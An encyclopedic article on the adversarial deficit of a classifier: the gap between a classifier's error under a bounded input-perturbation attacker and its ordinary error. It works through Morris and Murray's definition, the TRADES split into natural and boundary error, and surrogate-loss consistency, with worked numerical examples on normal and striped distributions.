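# The adversarial deficit of a classifier

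## Background: classifiers, attacks and the risks being compared

The adversarial deficit of a classifier is the probability that a randomly drawn input is labelled correctly but could be altered slightly by an attacker so that the classifier mislabels it. It measures how much error an attack adds to the classifier's existing error.

The adversarial deficit of a classifier is the gap between its error probabilities with and without an attacker. Morris and Murray (2024) gave it this name in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. The 2019 TRADES paper had already called it boundary error for the most familiar kind of attack. Both error probabilities, and the lowest value each can take, need exact definitions first.

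### Natural risk

A binary classifier labels every input 0 or 1. An input is a point x in a space of many dimensions. For example, a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel. The set of inputs labelled 1 describes the classifier completely, so mathematicians identify the classifier with that set and write A for both. Inputs in the complement of A, written Aᶜ, get label 0. The edge of A is the decision boundary.

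The data come from two classes. A share w0 of all inputs truly belongs to class 0 and the remaining share w1 to class 1. Within each class the inputs follow a distribution, ρ0 or ρ1, so that ρ0(A) is the probability that a random class-0 input lands in A. An error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0, with no credit for near misses. A class-0 input is then an error exactly when it lies in A, and a class-1 input exactly when it lies outside, which gives the natural risk:

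R(A) = w0 ρ0(A) + w1 ρ1(Aᶜ)

If a fifth of the mail in a mailbox is spam, and a filter flags 1% of the legitimate mail and misses 10% of the spam, the filter's natural risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 2.8%. Other authors call this standard risk or natural error. Morris and Murray call R(A) the "standard Bayes risk", which can mislead because most statisticians reserve "Bayes risk" for the minimum defined next. R(A) is a probability under the true distribution of the data, which the error rate on a test set only estimates.

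### The Bayes classifier and the floor under natural risk

The set A with the lowest natural risk is easy to find in theory if the two distributions are known and have densities, because each point can be considered separately. Including x in A adds w0ρ0(x) to the risk, since class-0 inputs there become errors, while leaving it out adds w1ρ1(x). Assigning label 1 where w1ρ1(x) exceeds w0ρ0(x) and label 0 where it is smaller therefore minimizes the risk. A classifier built this way is called a Bayes classifier. Where the two quantities are equal, either label will do, so there can be more than one Bayes classifier.

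What remains is the smaller of the two costs at every point. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, writes the minimum as an integral of exactly this kind, and in the present notation it reads

R* = ∫ min( w0ρ0(x), w1ρ1(x) ) dx.

R* is zero only if the classes never overlap. Where they do, the same x sometimes belongs to class 0 and sometimes to class 1, so whichever label a classifier gives it is sometimes wrong. Every classifier's risk is at least R*, and more data or a larger network cannot lower this bound because it depends only on the problem.

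*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes that each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. In an example with one measurement per input, the means are −1 and +1, the standard deviation is 1, and class 0, the left one, supplies 80% of the inputs. The Bayes classifier gives label 1 to everything above about 0.69. This cut is to the right of the midpoint because class 0 is much more common. By the paper's formula, the natural risk is 11.2%, the lowest any classifier can achieve on these data. Class-1 inputs below the cut contribute 7.6 points, and class-0 inputs above it contribute 3.6.

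### The attacker

An attacker tampers with the input before the classifier sees it. In the standard example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took Google's image classifier GoogLeNet and computed for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the network's loss. They then moved every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss. That is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. No viewer would notice the change, but GoogLeNet gave the picture a different label. Attacks also work on physical objects. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, list stickers that defeat the recognition of stop signs and eyeglasses that defeat face recognition.

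Such small steps can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If the weights have average size m and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn. For the same ε, the change in the sum therefore grows with the number of pixels.

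The greatest distance by which the attacker may move an input is the budget, ε. Distance can mean different things. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each single pixel, and Dobriban and colleagues mostly work with ordinary straight-line distance. In both cases the attacker may pick any point in a ball of radius ε around x, knows the classifier, and picks the worst point for it. The label y stays what it was. The adversarial risk, which many authors call robust error, is the expected worst case over that ball:

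J(A) = E [ max over x′ within ε of x of |1_A(x′) − y| ]

Here 1_A(x′) is 1 if x′ lies in A and 0 otherwise, so the term between the bars is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label. A class-0 input therefore counts as an error if the ball around it contains any point of A, and a class-1 input counts as an error if the ball around it contains any point outside A. Some authors include the surface of the ball, while others, including Morris and Murray, leave it out. This makes no difference to J if the data have a density.

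A low natural risk does not imply a low adversarial risk. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of the images. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, the classifier erred on 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily. Their attack is the most damaging one that this budget allows against a linear classifier, so the 99% estimates J itself, not just the success rate of a weaker attack.

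Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to lower the loss in this worst case. An inner maximization looks for the most harmful permitted change to each input, and an outer minimization adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the changed inputs. They trace this min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald. Kim and Kwon start from the same form nine years later and call ε the "adversarial budget".

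A network in training minimizes a smooth loss and can only represent the sets A that its architecture permits. J instead counts errors and is defined for any set A that has a probability, which makes it much easier to reason about but somewhat remote from practice.

### Two risks, two best classifiers

J(A) is never below R(A). The ball around x contains x itself, so the attacker can always leave the input unchanged, and any input misclassified without an attack still counts as an error under attack. The two risks are equal at ε = 0. Increasing ε only adds to the attacker's options, so J(A) cannot decrease.

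A classifier with the lowest possible J is an adversarial Bayes classifier. Frank notes that one always exists, but finding it is much harder than finding a Bayes classifier. The point-by-point argument no longer works, because the label at x determines whether an attacker can cause an error by moving an input within ε of x to x. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes in a row, holding 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The Bayes classifier assigns a strip in the middle to the middle class. A classifier that never uses the middle label has lower adversarial risk. It misclassifies the 30% of the data in the middle class, but it has only one boundary for an attacker to exploit, while the Bayes classifier has two.

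Even the best classifier may have an adversarial risk well above R*. Suppose the classes are equally common, with class 0 spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and class 1 evenly over the interval from 1 to 2. A cut at 1 makes no errors, so R* is zero. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move every input between 0.9 and 1.1 across the cut, so J is 10%. No other classifier does better. Each class-0 input between 0.8 and 1 can be paired with the class-1 input 0.2 to its right. The attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and whatever label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two. The pairs make up 20% of the data, so at least 10% must be errors. The same argument explains why, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states, adversarial risk under this definition can be zero only if the regions where the two classes occur are at least 2ε apart.

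*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) measures adversarial risk relative to R* rather than the lowest achievable J, so its measure includes this unavoidable part. Over the broad family of distributions in the paper, the worst-case gap between R* and the lowest achievable J is above zero for every positive budget, even with exact knowledge of the distribution.

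The two floors also generally belong to different classifiers. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and an 80:20 split, suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.5. Against any classifier that cuts the line at a single point, the attacker does best by pushing class-0 inputs to the right and class-1 inputs to the left, each by the full 0.5. This amounts to the original problem with means at −0.5 and +0.5. The classes are harder to tell apart, so the higher frequency of class 0 matters more and the best cut moves from 0.69 to 1.39. Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier of any other shape does better against this attacker. Their formulas give the following risks, and the last row adds a classifier that ignores its input.

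| Classifier | Natural risk R | Adversarial risk J at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 above 0.69 (Bayes classifier) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Label 1 above 1.39 (adversarial Bayes classifier) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Label 0 for everything | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The Bayes classifier has the lowest natural risk of the three and the highest adversarial risk. Under attack it does slightly worse than the constant classifier, which misclassifies every class-1 input but whose output no attacker can change. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) contains a more general result about a joint score, defined as natural risk plus a weighted penalty for vulnerability to attack. If no Bayes classifier satisfies a certain margin condition on the data, and the weight is large enough, then some other classifier has a lower joint score than every Bayes classifier.

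In some ordinary cases, the same classifier minimizes both R and J. If the two normal classes are equally common and the budget is less than half the distance between their means, both best cuts are at the midpoint. Once the budget reaches half that distance, the attacker can push the two classes past each other, and the classifier can do no better than give everything the same label and be wrong half the time. Class imbalance makes the two cuts differ in this example, and Dobriban and colleagues point out that real datasets are often imbalanced.

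## Definition and calculation of the deficit

Morris and Murray define the deficit for a wide family of attackers, including one who may move each input anywhere within the budget ε.

### The attack function

Morris and Murray start with an attack function, φ(x; A), which equals 1 if the attacker can push the input x across the decision boundary of A, in either direction, and 0 otherwise. For an attacker limited only by the budget, φ equals 1 at the points closer than ε to the boundary. Other choices of φ describe weaker attackers, such as one who succeeds only where a random nudge has a high enough chance of changing the label. Morris and Murray call all of these functions "deterministic" because the classifier and the attack function together determine whether an attack at x succeeds.

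The function φ does not take the true label y as an input. The definition accounts for y later, when it combines φ with the distributions of the two classes. The true label matters because changing the classifier's output does harm only if the original output was correct. If a spam filter has wrongly flagged a legitimate email, for example, pushing the email across the boundary corrects the mistake.

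Λ0(A) is the set of attackable inputs that the classifier labels 0, and Λ1(A) is the set of those it labels 1. These labels may differ from the true ones. If the inputs are numbers and the classifier gives label 1 above a threshold t, then Λ0(A) is the interval from t − ε to t, and Λ1(A) is the interval from t to t + ε.

### Deriving the formula

A class-0 input is an error under attack if it already lies in A, or if it lies outside A and the attacker can push it in. Class-1 inputs follow the same rule with the sides exchanged. The risk under a general attack is therefore

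J(A) = w0 ρ0( Λ0(A) ∪ A ) + w1 ρ1( Λ1(A) ∪ Aᶜ ),

and the adversarial deficit is the part of it that exceeds the natural risk:

D(A) = J(A) − R(A).

The set Λ0(A) lies entirely outside A, so the two sets in the first union have no point in common, and the probability of the union is the sum of their probabilities. The same holds for Λ1(A) and Aᶜ. Writing out both sums gives

J(A) = w0 ρ0(Λ0(A)) + w0 ρ0(A) + w1 ρ1(Λ1(A)) + w1 ρ1(Aᶜ).

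The second and fourth terms add up to R(A). Subtracting them leaves

D(A) = w0 ρ0(Λ0(A)) + w1 ρ1(Λ1(A)).

The first term is the probability of drawing a class-0 input that the classifier labels 0 and the attacker can change to label 1. The second is the same probability with 0 and 1 swapped. The classifier labels every input in either term correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

Misclassified inputs never count twice, because the formula pairs each attackable set with only one class. A class-0 input that lies in A, close to the boundary, is already misclassified. The attacker could change its predicted label, so it also belongs to Λ1(A), but the formula measures Λ1(A) only by its class-1 inputs. The misclassified input therefore enters J once, through the term w0ρ0(A), and does not enter D. The pairing also means that D counts only inputs whose true label matches the classifier's,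 so φ does not need the true label.

The definition also allows for a one-sided attacker. Spammers disguise spam, for example, but hardly anyone disguises legitimate mail. If label 1 means spam, one can set φ to 0 everywhere outside A. Λ0(A) is then empty, and D reduces to the probability that a message is spam that the filter catches undisguised but would miss in disguise. Morris and Murray's theorems do not cover this attacker because they assume that φ(x; A) = φ(x; Aᶜ), meaning that swapping the two labels everywhere leaves the same inputs open to attack.

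### An example with two normal classes

In this example, the two classes are again normal with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, but class 0 supplies 75% of the inputs and class 1 supplies 25%. The attacker's budget is 0.5.

The Bayes threshold is the point where the weighted densities of the two classes are equal. For these classes the condition reduces to e^(2t) = 3, where 3 is the ratio of the weights, so t = ½ ln 3, or about 0.549.

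Under attack, the best threshold satisfies a different condition. Raising t slightly rescues the class-0 inputs at t − ε, which the attacker could just push over the old threshold, and gives up the class-1 inputs at t + ε, which were just out of reach. At the best threshold the gain and the loss balance:

w0 ρ0(t − ε) = w1 ρ1(t + ε).

Here e^t = 3, so t = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. According to *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), earlier work derived necessary conditions on the boundary of an adversarial Bayes classifier, assuming continuous class densities and a sufficiently regular classifier.

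The deficit at the Bayes threshold is the sum of the shares of inputs in two strips. The strip from 0.049 to 0.549 contains 8.64% of class 0, all of it correctly labelled. Class 0 makes up three quarters of all inputs, so this is 6.48% of the total. The strip from 0.549 to 1.049 contains 19.36% of class 1, which makes up the other quarter, so this is 4.84% of the total. The deficit is therefore 11.32%.

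Calculating the deficit from its definition takes more steps but gives the same figure. Under attack, the classifier misclassifies class-0 inputs above 0.049 and class-1 inputs below 1.049. These make up 14.70% and 51.97% of their classes, so J is 0.75 × 14.70 + 0.25 × 51.97, or 24.02%. Subtracting the natural risk of 12.70% leaves a deficit of 11.32%.

| Classifier | Natural risk R | Class-0 part of D | Class-1 part of D | Deficit D | Adversarial risk J |
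|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 above 0.549 (Bayes classifier) | 12.70% | 6.48% | 4.84% | 11.32% | 24.02% |
| Label 1 above 1.099 (adversarial Bayes classifier) | 14.83% | 2.78% | 4.65% | 7.43% | 22.25% |
| Label 0 for everything | 25.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.00% |

In the second row R and D appear to sum to 22.26% only because of rounding.

Moving the threshold from 0.549 to 1.099 raises the natural risk by 2.1 points and lowers the deficit by 3.9 points. Nearly all of the reduction in deficit comes from class 0, whose inputs thin out quickly to the right. The class-1 part hardly changes, because its strip moves from just below the class-1 mean to just above it, where class-1 inputs are almost as dense. The constant classifier has no deficit, but it has the highest adversarial risk of the three.

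With the same numbers, 18.2% of all inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary at the Bayes threshold, and the attacker can change the classifier's label for all of them. This group includes the 6.9% of all inputs that are near the boundary and already misclassified. Adding the whole 18.2% to the natural risk would count those inputs twice and give an adversarial risk of 30.9% instead of 24.0%.

That 6.9% is the deficit of the opposite classifier, Aᶜ, which gives label 0 above 0.549 and label 1 below. The two classifiers have the same boundary and therefore the same attackable inputs, but each labels correctly the inputs that the other gets wrong. For any attack that treats the two labels alike, D(A) and D(Aᶜ) therefore add up to the share of inputs whose label the attacker can flip.

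### "Bayes risk" and other names

Morris and Murray use "standard Bayes risk" to mean R(A), the quantity they subtract, not the minimum R*. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) follows the more common usage, defining the "adversarial Bayes risk" as the infimum of adversarial risk over all measurable sets. It calls the natural risk of a particular set its "classification risk".

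Reading "Bayes risk" as R* changes the results. In the example R* is 12.7%, and subtracting it from each adversarial risk gives 11.3% for the Bayes classifier, 9.6% for the adversarial Bayes classifier and 12.3% for the constant classifier, which now has the largest value instead of the smallest. The difference J − R*, which Zhang, Peng and Yang study, is a legitimate measure, but it includes errors that a poorly chosen classifier makes even without an attack.

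The published version, which the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* accepted in October 2025, keeps the definition, the derived formula and the phrase "standard Bayes risk", but defines φ more precisely. In the 2024 preprint, Morris and Murray set φ to 1 if the adversary "can attack the point x". In the journal, they require that the adversary can move x from A to its complement or back. The older wording could include an attack that changes an input without changing its label, which would add nothing to the error.

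The journal version also replaces the essential supremum in the preprint's formula for the deficit of the attacker with a budget with the ordinary supremum. The essential supremum is a maximum that ignores sets of zero volume. The two can give very different deficits. Suppose that the Bayes classifier in the example also gave label 1 to the single number −1. Its natural risk would stay at 12.7%, since the chance of drawing exactly that number is zero. But −1 is the mean of class 0, and 38.3% of class-0 inputs lie within 0.5 of it. Under the ordinary supremum, all of these inputs become open to attack, which raises the deficit from 11.3% to 40.0%, while under the essential supremum it stays at 11.3%.

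The name "adversarial deficit" does not seem to have spread beyond this paper. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, pose their problem without it and call R(A) the "standard risk". Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, divide the deficit by ε and call the result the adversarial total variation. Both 2026 papers absorb the class shares w0 and w1 into the distributions ρ0 and ρ1, so their formulas look unweighted but give the same numbers.

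### Basic properties

The deficit is at least 0 and at most 1 − R(A), because it counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack. A classifier that is wrong 90% of the time therefore has a deficit of at most 10%. Some classifiers reach the upper limit. For example, when one class fills the interval from 0 to 1 and the other fills the interval from 1 to 2, a classifier that separates them at 1 has no natural risk. An attacker with a budget above 1 can push every input across that boundary, so the deficit is 100%.

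For a fixed classifier, the deficit never decreases as the budget grows. R(A) does not depend on ε, so any increase in adversarial risk increases the deficit by the same amount. At the Bayes threshold of the example, D is 1.9% for a budget of 0.1, 11.3% for 0.5, 26.9% for 1 and 61.3% for 2. As the budget grows further, D approaches 87.3%, the share of inputs the classifier gets right.

The deficit of the *best* classifier under attack behaves differently, because that classifier changes with the budget ε. At ε = 0.5 its deficit is 7.4%. At ε = 0.75 the best threshold is about 2.197, so far to the right that the classifier rarely predicts 1. Its natural risk is then 22.2% and its deficit only 2.7%. At ε = 1 and above, always predicting 0 is optimal and the deficit is zero. The deficit can therefore be smaller under a stronger attacker, because the classifier chosen to resist the attack has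 few correct predictions left that an attacker could change.

A constant classifier has no deficit against an attacker who moves inputs. For a general attack function φ, Morris and Murray have to assume this, so they require φ to be zero whenever the classifier gives every point the same label. They study "metric" attacks, in which success at x depends only on how the classifier labels the points within ε of x. Without the requirement, a function that equals 1 everywhere would be a metric attack, and even a constant classifier would count as open to attack at every point.

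A classifier that uses both labels can still have a deficit of zero. The deficit is zero if no correctly labelled input lies within ε of the boundary, as when a gap wider than 2ε separates the classes and the boundary runs through the middle of it.

Enlarging A may raise or lower the deficit. The attackable region is empty both when A is empty and when A is the whole space, so it has to grow and then shrink as A grows. Morris and Murray prove the sharper result that if φ is monotone in A and takes the same value on a set and its complement, then φ does not depend on A. The deficit of a set therefore gives no general bound on the deficits of its subsets.

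The deficit does add up across regions of the input space. Morris and Murray write D(A; E) for the part that comes from inputs in a region E:

D(A; E) = w0 ρ0(Λ0(A) ∩ E) + w1 ρ1(Λ1(A) ∩ E).

This relative deficit compares a classifier A with the classifier that remains after removing E from A. For example, raising the threshold from 0.549 to 1.099 removes the strip between the two thresholds, so E is that strip. Before the change, the strip contributes 4.84 points of deficit, all from class-1 inputs that the attacker could push below 0.549. Afterwards it contributes 2.78 points, all from class-0 inputs that the attacker could push above 1.099. The other 6.48 points of the old deficit came from class-0 inputs below 0.549, which the attacker can no longer push over the threshold. The other 4.65 points of the new deficit come from class-1 inputs above 1.099.

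## The TRADES split into natural error and boundary error

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split adversarial risk into natural error and boundary error. They used the split to design TRADES, a training method that lowers both errors together and has a setting for the weight of each. Five years later, Morris and Murray generalized boundary error and named it the adversarial deficit.

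### The decomposition

A network computes a score f(x), and the sign of the score is the classifier's label. The labels are −1 and +1 in place of 0 and 1, so the product f(x)y is positive when the classifier is right about x and negative when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues define three quantities:

- natural error is the probability that f(x)y ≤ 0;
- robust error is the probability that f(x′)y ≤ 0 for some x′ within ε of x;
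- boundary error is the probability that f(x)y > 0 and that f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0 for some x′ within ε of x.

Their decomposition is

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

To prove it, take one input x with label y and check that both sides count it equally often. There are three cases.

An input x with f(x)y ≤ 0 is a natural error. It is also a robust error, because the perturbation ball around x includes x. It cannot be a boundary error, which requires f(x)y > 0. It therefore counts once in the robust error and once in the sum of the natural and boundary errors.

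If f(x)y > 0 and some x′ in the ball has f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0, then f(x′)y ≤ 0 too, because f(x) and y have the same sign. The input is a robust error and a boundary error but not a natural error, so it again adds one to each side of the equation.

If f(x)y > 0 and no such x′ exists, every score in the ball has the sign of y, so the input adds 0 to both sides. Averaging over all inputs gives the equation.

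The inputs in the second case are the correctly labelled ones that the attacker can push across the boundary, as in the formula for D. Boundary error is therefore D(A) for an attacker limited only by the budget, with A as the set of inputs that get label +1. The definitions differ in two conventions. Zhang and colleagues include the surface of the ball, which Morris and Murray leave out, and they count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels, although their classifier outputs +1 there. The second difference can matter if the score touches zero without crossing it. For example, the score f(x) = x² gives label +1 everywhere, so no attacker can change any label and D is zero. But the score is zero at x = 0, so by the 2019 definition every +1 input within ε of that point is a boundary error.

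### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the split with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The interval consists of stripes of width ε, and the true label alternates from one stripe to the next. With a budget of ε = 0.1, there are ten stripes. Inputs from 0 to 0.1 have label −1, those from 0.1 to 0.2 have label +1, and so on.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
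|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (follows the stripes) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All-one classifier (label +1 everywhere) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier makes no mistakes without an attack. But no stripe is wider than the budget, so the attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe and cause it to be misclassified. The all-one classifier is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no decision boundary, so an attack adds no errors.

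No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here, by the earlier pairing argument. Each −1 input pairs with the +1 input 0.1 to its right, the pairs cover the whole interval, and every classifier makes a robust error on at least one input in each pair.

A user who cares less about attacks can minimize natural error plus β times boundary error, for some weight β. The Bayes classifier then scores β and the all-one classifier scores 1/2, so the Bayes classifier is better when β is below 1/2. The TRADES objective includes a similar weight.

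### Replacing errors with a smooth loss

Both parts of the split are hard to minimize directly. Zhang and colleagues note that minimizing the number of errors is NP-hard in general, even without an attacker, so no known algorithm does it efficiently. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, does not help either, because the derivative of an error count is zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. A small adjustment to the network usually changes none of its predictions on the training data, so the error count stays the same and does not show which direction is better.

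Training therefore minimizes a surrogate loss ℓ of the margin f(x)y, such as the hinge loss max(1 − f(x)y, 0). The hinge loss is zero for inputs classified correctly with a margin of at least 1, equals 1 when the score is zero, and keeps growing as the score moves further toward the wrong class.

A surrogate loss ℓ is useful only if minimizing it leads to the right labels. Suppose a share η of the inputs at a point x has label +1. A score s there has an average loss of ηℓ(s) + (1 − η)ℓ(−s). The loss is *classification-calibrated* if, whenever η differs from 1/2, the lowest average loss among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest average loss overall.

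With the hinge loss and η = 0.75, a score s between −1 and 1 has an average loss of 1 − s/2. The minimum is 0.5, at s = 1, while the lowest average loss for a score of zero or below is 1. Choosing the wrong sign therefore raises the average surrogate loss at least 0.5 above its minimum. It also raises the probability of error at that point by 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75. With the exponential loss, e^(−f(x)y), the same mistake can raise the average loss by as little as 0.134.

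A function ψ describes this exchange rate between error and surrogate loss. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, and for the exponential loss ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that, for any calibrated loss,

R(f) − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹( Rℓ(f) − Rℓ* ),

where Rℓ(f) is the expected surrogate loss and Rℓ* is its lowest possible value. If training with the hinge loss ends 0.02 above the lowest possible loss, the natural risk is at most 2 points above R*. With the exponential loss, the same shortfall guarantees only that it is within about 20 points.

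### The upper bound

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues extends this guarantee to attacked data. In the notation used so far, it has two steps:

J(f) − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹( Rℓ(f) − Rℓ* ) + D(f)

≤ ψ⁻¹( Rℓ(f) − Rℓ* ) + E [ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ].

The left side is J − R*, not the deficit D = J − R. The decomposition gives J − R* = (R − R*) + D, and applying the 2006 result to R − R* gives the first line.

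The second line replaces D with an upper bound that training can minimize. D is the probability that an input is both near the boundary and correctly labelled. Dropping the second condition can only increase this probability, so D is at most the probability that an input is near the boundary. If x is near the boundary, some x′ in the ball around it has a score of the opposite sign, which makes f(x)f(x′) negative. The surrogate loss is at least 1 for any negative argument, so its expected maximum over the ball is at least the probability of being near the boundary. The bound holds for every positive λ because dividing by λ does not change any sign.

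### Where the bound is loose

The penalty does not depend on y because it drops the condition that the input is correctly classified. It compares f(x) with f(x′), so it also counts misclassified inputs near the boundary. Suppose an input with label +1 has a score of −0.2, and a nearby point has a score of +0.2. Moving the input to that point would correct the error, so the input contributes nothing to the deficit. But with the hinge loss and λ = 1, the input adds at least 1.04 to the penalty, in addition to its loss in the accuracy term.

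In effect, the bound adds the share of inputs that lie near the boundary, whether or not they are classified correctly, to the natural risk. It therefore counts misclassified inputs near the boundary twice, which can change which classifier looks best. The next table again uses the two normal classes with means −1 and +1, a 75:25 split and a budget of 0.5. It leaves out the smooth loss and adds the natural risk to the share of inputs near the boundary.

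| Classifier | Natural risk R | Share within 0.5 of the boundary | Sum | Adversarial risk J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 above 0.549 (Bayes) | 12.7% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 24.0% |
| Label 1 above 1.099 (adversarial Bayes) | 14.8% | 13.3% | 28.1% | 22.3% |
| Label 0 for everything | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The constant classifier has the lowest sum and the highest adversarial risk. Reducing the weight on the share near the boundary to between about 0.44 and 0.76 fixes the ranking by giving the adversarial Bayes classifier the lowest sum of the three. The right weight depends on the data, which is one reason to tune λ in practice.

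Theorem 3.2 shows that the upper bound is tight in a limited sense. For any gap θ between 0 and 1, some distribution, score function and λ make J − R* equal θ while the bound holds with almost no slack. So no better bound of the same form can hold for all distributions and classifiers. For a particular network and dataset, the bound may still be far above J − R*.

The proof also uses an unusual example, with two possible inputs, both more often +1 than −1, and a score that is negative everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary, so its deficit is zero and the whole gap θ is excess natural error. Making λ small brings the penalty as close to zero as desired. The theorem therefore shows that the accuracy term cannot be improved in general, but not how closely the penalty follows a deficit above zero.

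Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on real data. They trained a small network with the hinge loss to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, and estimated both sides of the inequality on test images. For four values of λ, the two sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068. They describe this gap as very small, but J − R* was 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the quantity it was meant to bound. The accuracy term was below 0.001 for all four values, so nearly all of the gap came from the penalty.

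### The training method

The TRADES objective drops ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and minimizes the two remaining terms:

E [ ℓ( f(x)y ) + max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ].

Minimizing the first term trains the classifier to predict correct labels. Minimizing the second trains it to keep its scores the same throughout the ball, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A small λ puts more weight on robustness. According to Zhang and colleagues, the solution in the striped example approaches the all-one classifier as λ goes to zero and the Bayes classifier as λ goes to infinity.

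The method of Mądry and colleagues has a single term, the expected maximum of ℓ(f(x′)y), which compares the score at the attacked input with the true label. In TRADES the true label appears only in the first term. The penalty therefore needs no labels, and Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can help estimate it. However, for a misclassified input, the penalty is lower when the whole ball gets the same wrong label, and only the first term counteracts this.

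For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace ℓ with cross-entropy, a standard loss that compares two lists of class probabilities, and multiply the penalty by 1/λ. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled examples.
2. For each input x, create a starting point x′ by adding random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every coordinate.
3. Compute how the cross-entropy between the outputs at x and x′ changes with each coordinate of x′. Move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that increases it. If x′ has left the ball, project it back. Repeat K times.
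4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the average of the ordinary loss at x plus 1/λ times the cross-entropy between the outputs at x and x′.

The search in step 3 needs the noise from step 2 to get started. The cross-entropy between the two outputs is lowest when they are identical, as they are at x′ = x, so the gradient there is zero and the search has no direction to follow. A small random shift moves x′ off this minimum. The method of Mądry and colleagues does not have this problem, because the loss against the true label generally has a nonzero gradient at x.

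On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031 and ten steps of 0.007. The noise is about a thirtieth of the budget, and the ten steps together are more than long enough to reach the edge of the ball. The repeated search slows training, and they estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

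Theorem 3.1 does not fully cover this procedure because the theorem uses the true maximum over the ball, while ten gradient steps may find a less harmful point. The penalty computed in training can be lower than the true one, so the sum is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues describe both the approximate search and the extension to many classes as heuristics.

### When minimizing a surrogate minimizes adversarial risk

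An upper bound limits how high a classifier's adversarial risk can be, but minimizing the bound does not necessarily minimize the risk. Later work examined this problem for the adversarial surrogate risk, the expected maximum of ℓ(f(x′)y), which Mądry and colleagues used as their objective. A loss is *adversarially consistent* if, for every data distribution, any sequence of score functions that drives the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum also drives J to its minimum.

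*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proved that no convex loss of the margin can be adversarially consistent, which rules out the hinge, exponential and logistic losses. Most common convex losses are consistent when there is no attacker.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts a short counterexample from that earlier work. In one dimension, let both classes be equally common and spread evenly over [−1, 1], and let the budget be 2, so the attacker can move any input to any other point in the interval. The best possible J is 1/2, which any constant classifier achieves. Suppose instead that the score is 1/n at 0 and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can move every −1 input to 0 and every +1 input away from it, so J is 1 for every n. The hinge loss under attack is 1 + 1/n for every input, which approaches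 1, the lowest possible value, as n grows. Training could therefore bring the surrogate arbitrarily close to its minimum while the classifier stays wrong on every attacked input. Replacing the single point with a short interval around 0 does not change the result.

The trick works because scores close to zero cost almost nothing extra, whatever their sign. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. A loss is adversarially consistent exactly when some score s satisfies

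½ ( ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) ) < ℓ(0).

In words, when the two labels are equally likely, committing to one of them must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss never satisfies this condition, since its average at s and −s is at least its value at 0. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for margins of zero or below, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays there. It satisfies the condition, since its average at ρ and −ρ is 1/2, while ℓ(0) is 1. A sigmoid loss, which falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve, satisfies the condition if its midpoint lies at a positive margin. With its midpoint at zero, as in the version Zhang and colleagues list, it fails because the average always equals ℓ(0).

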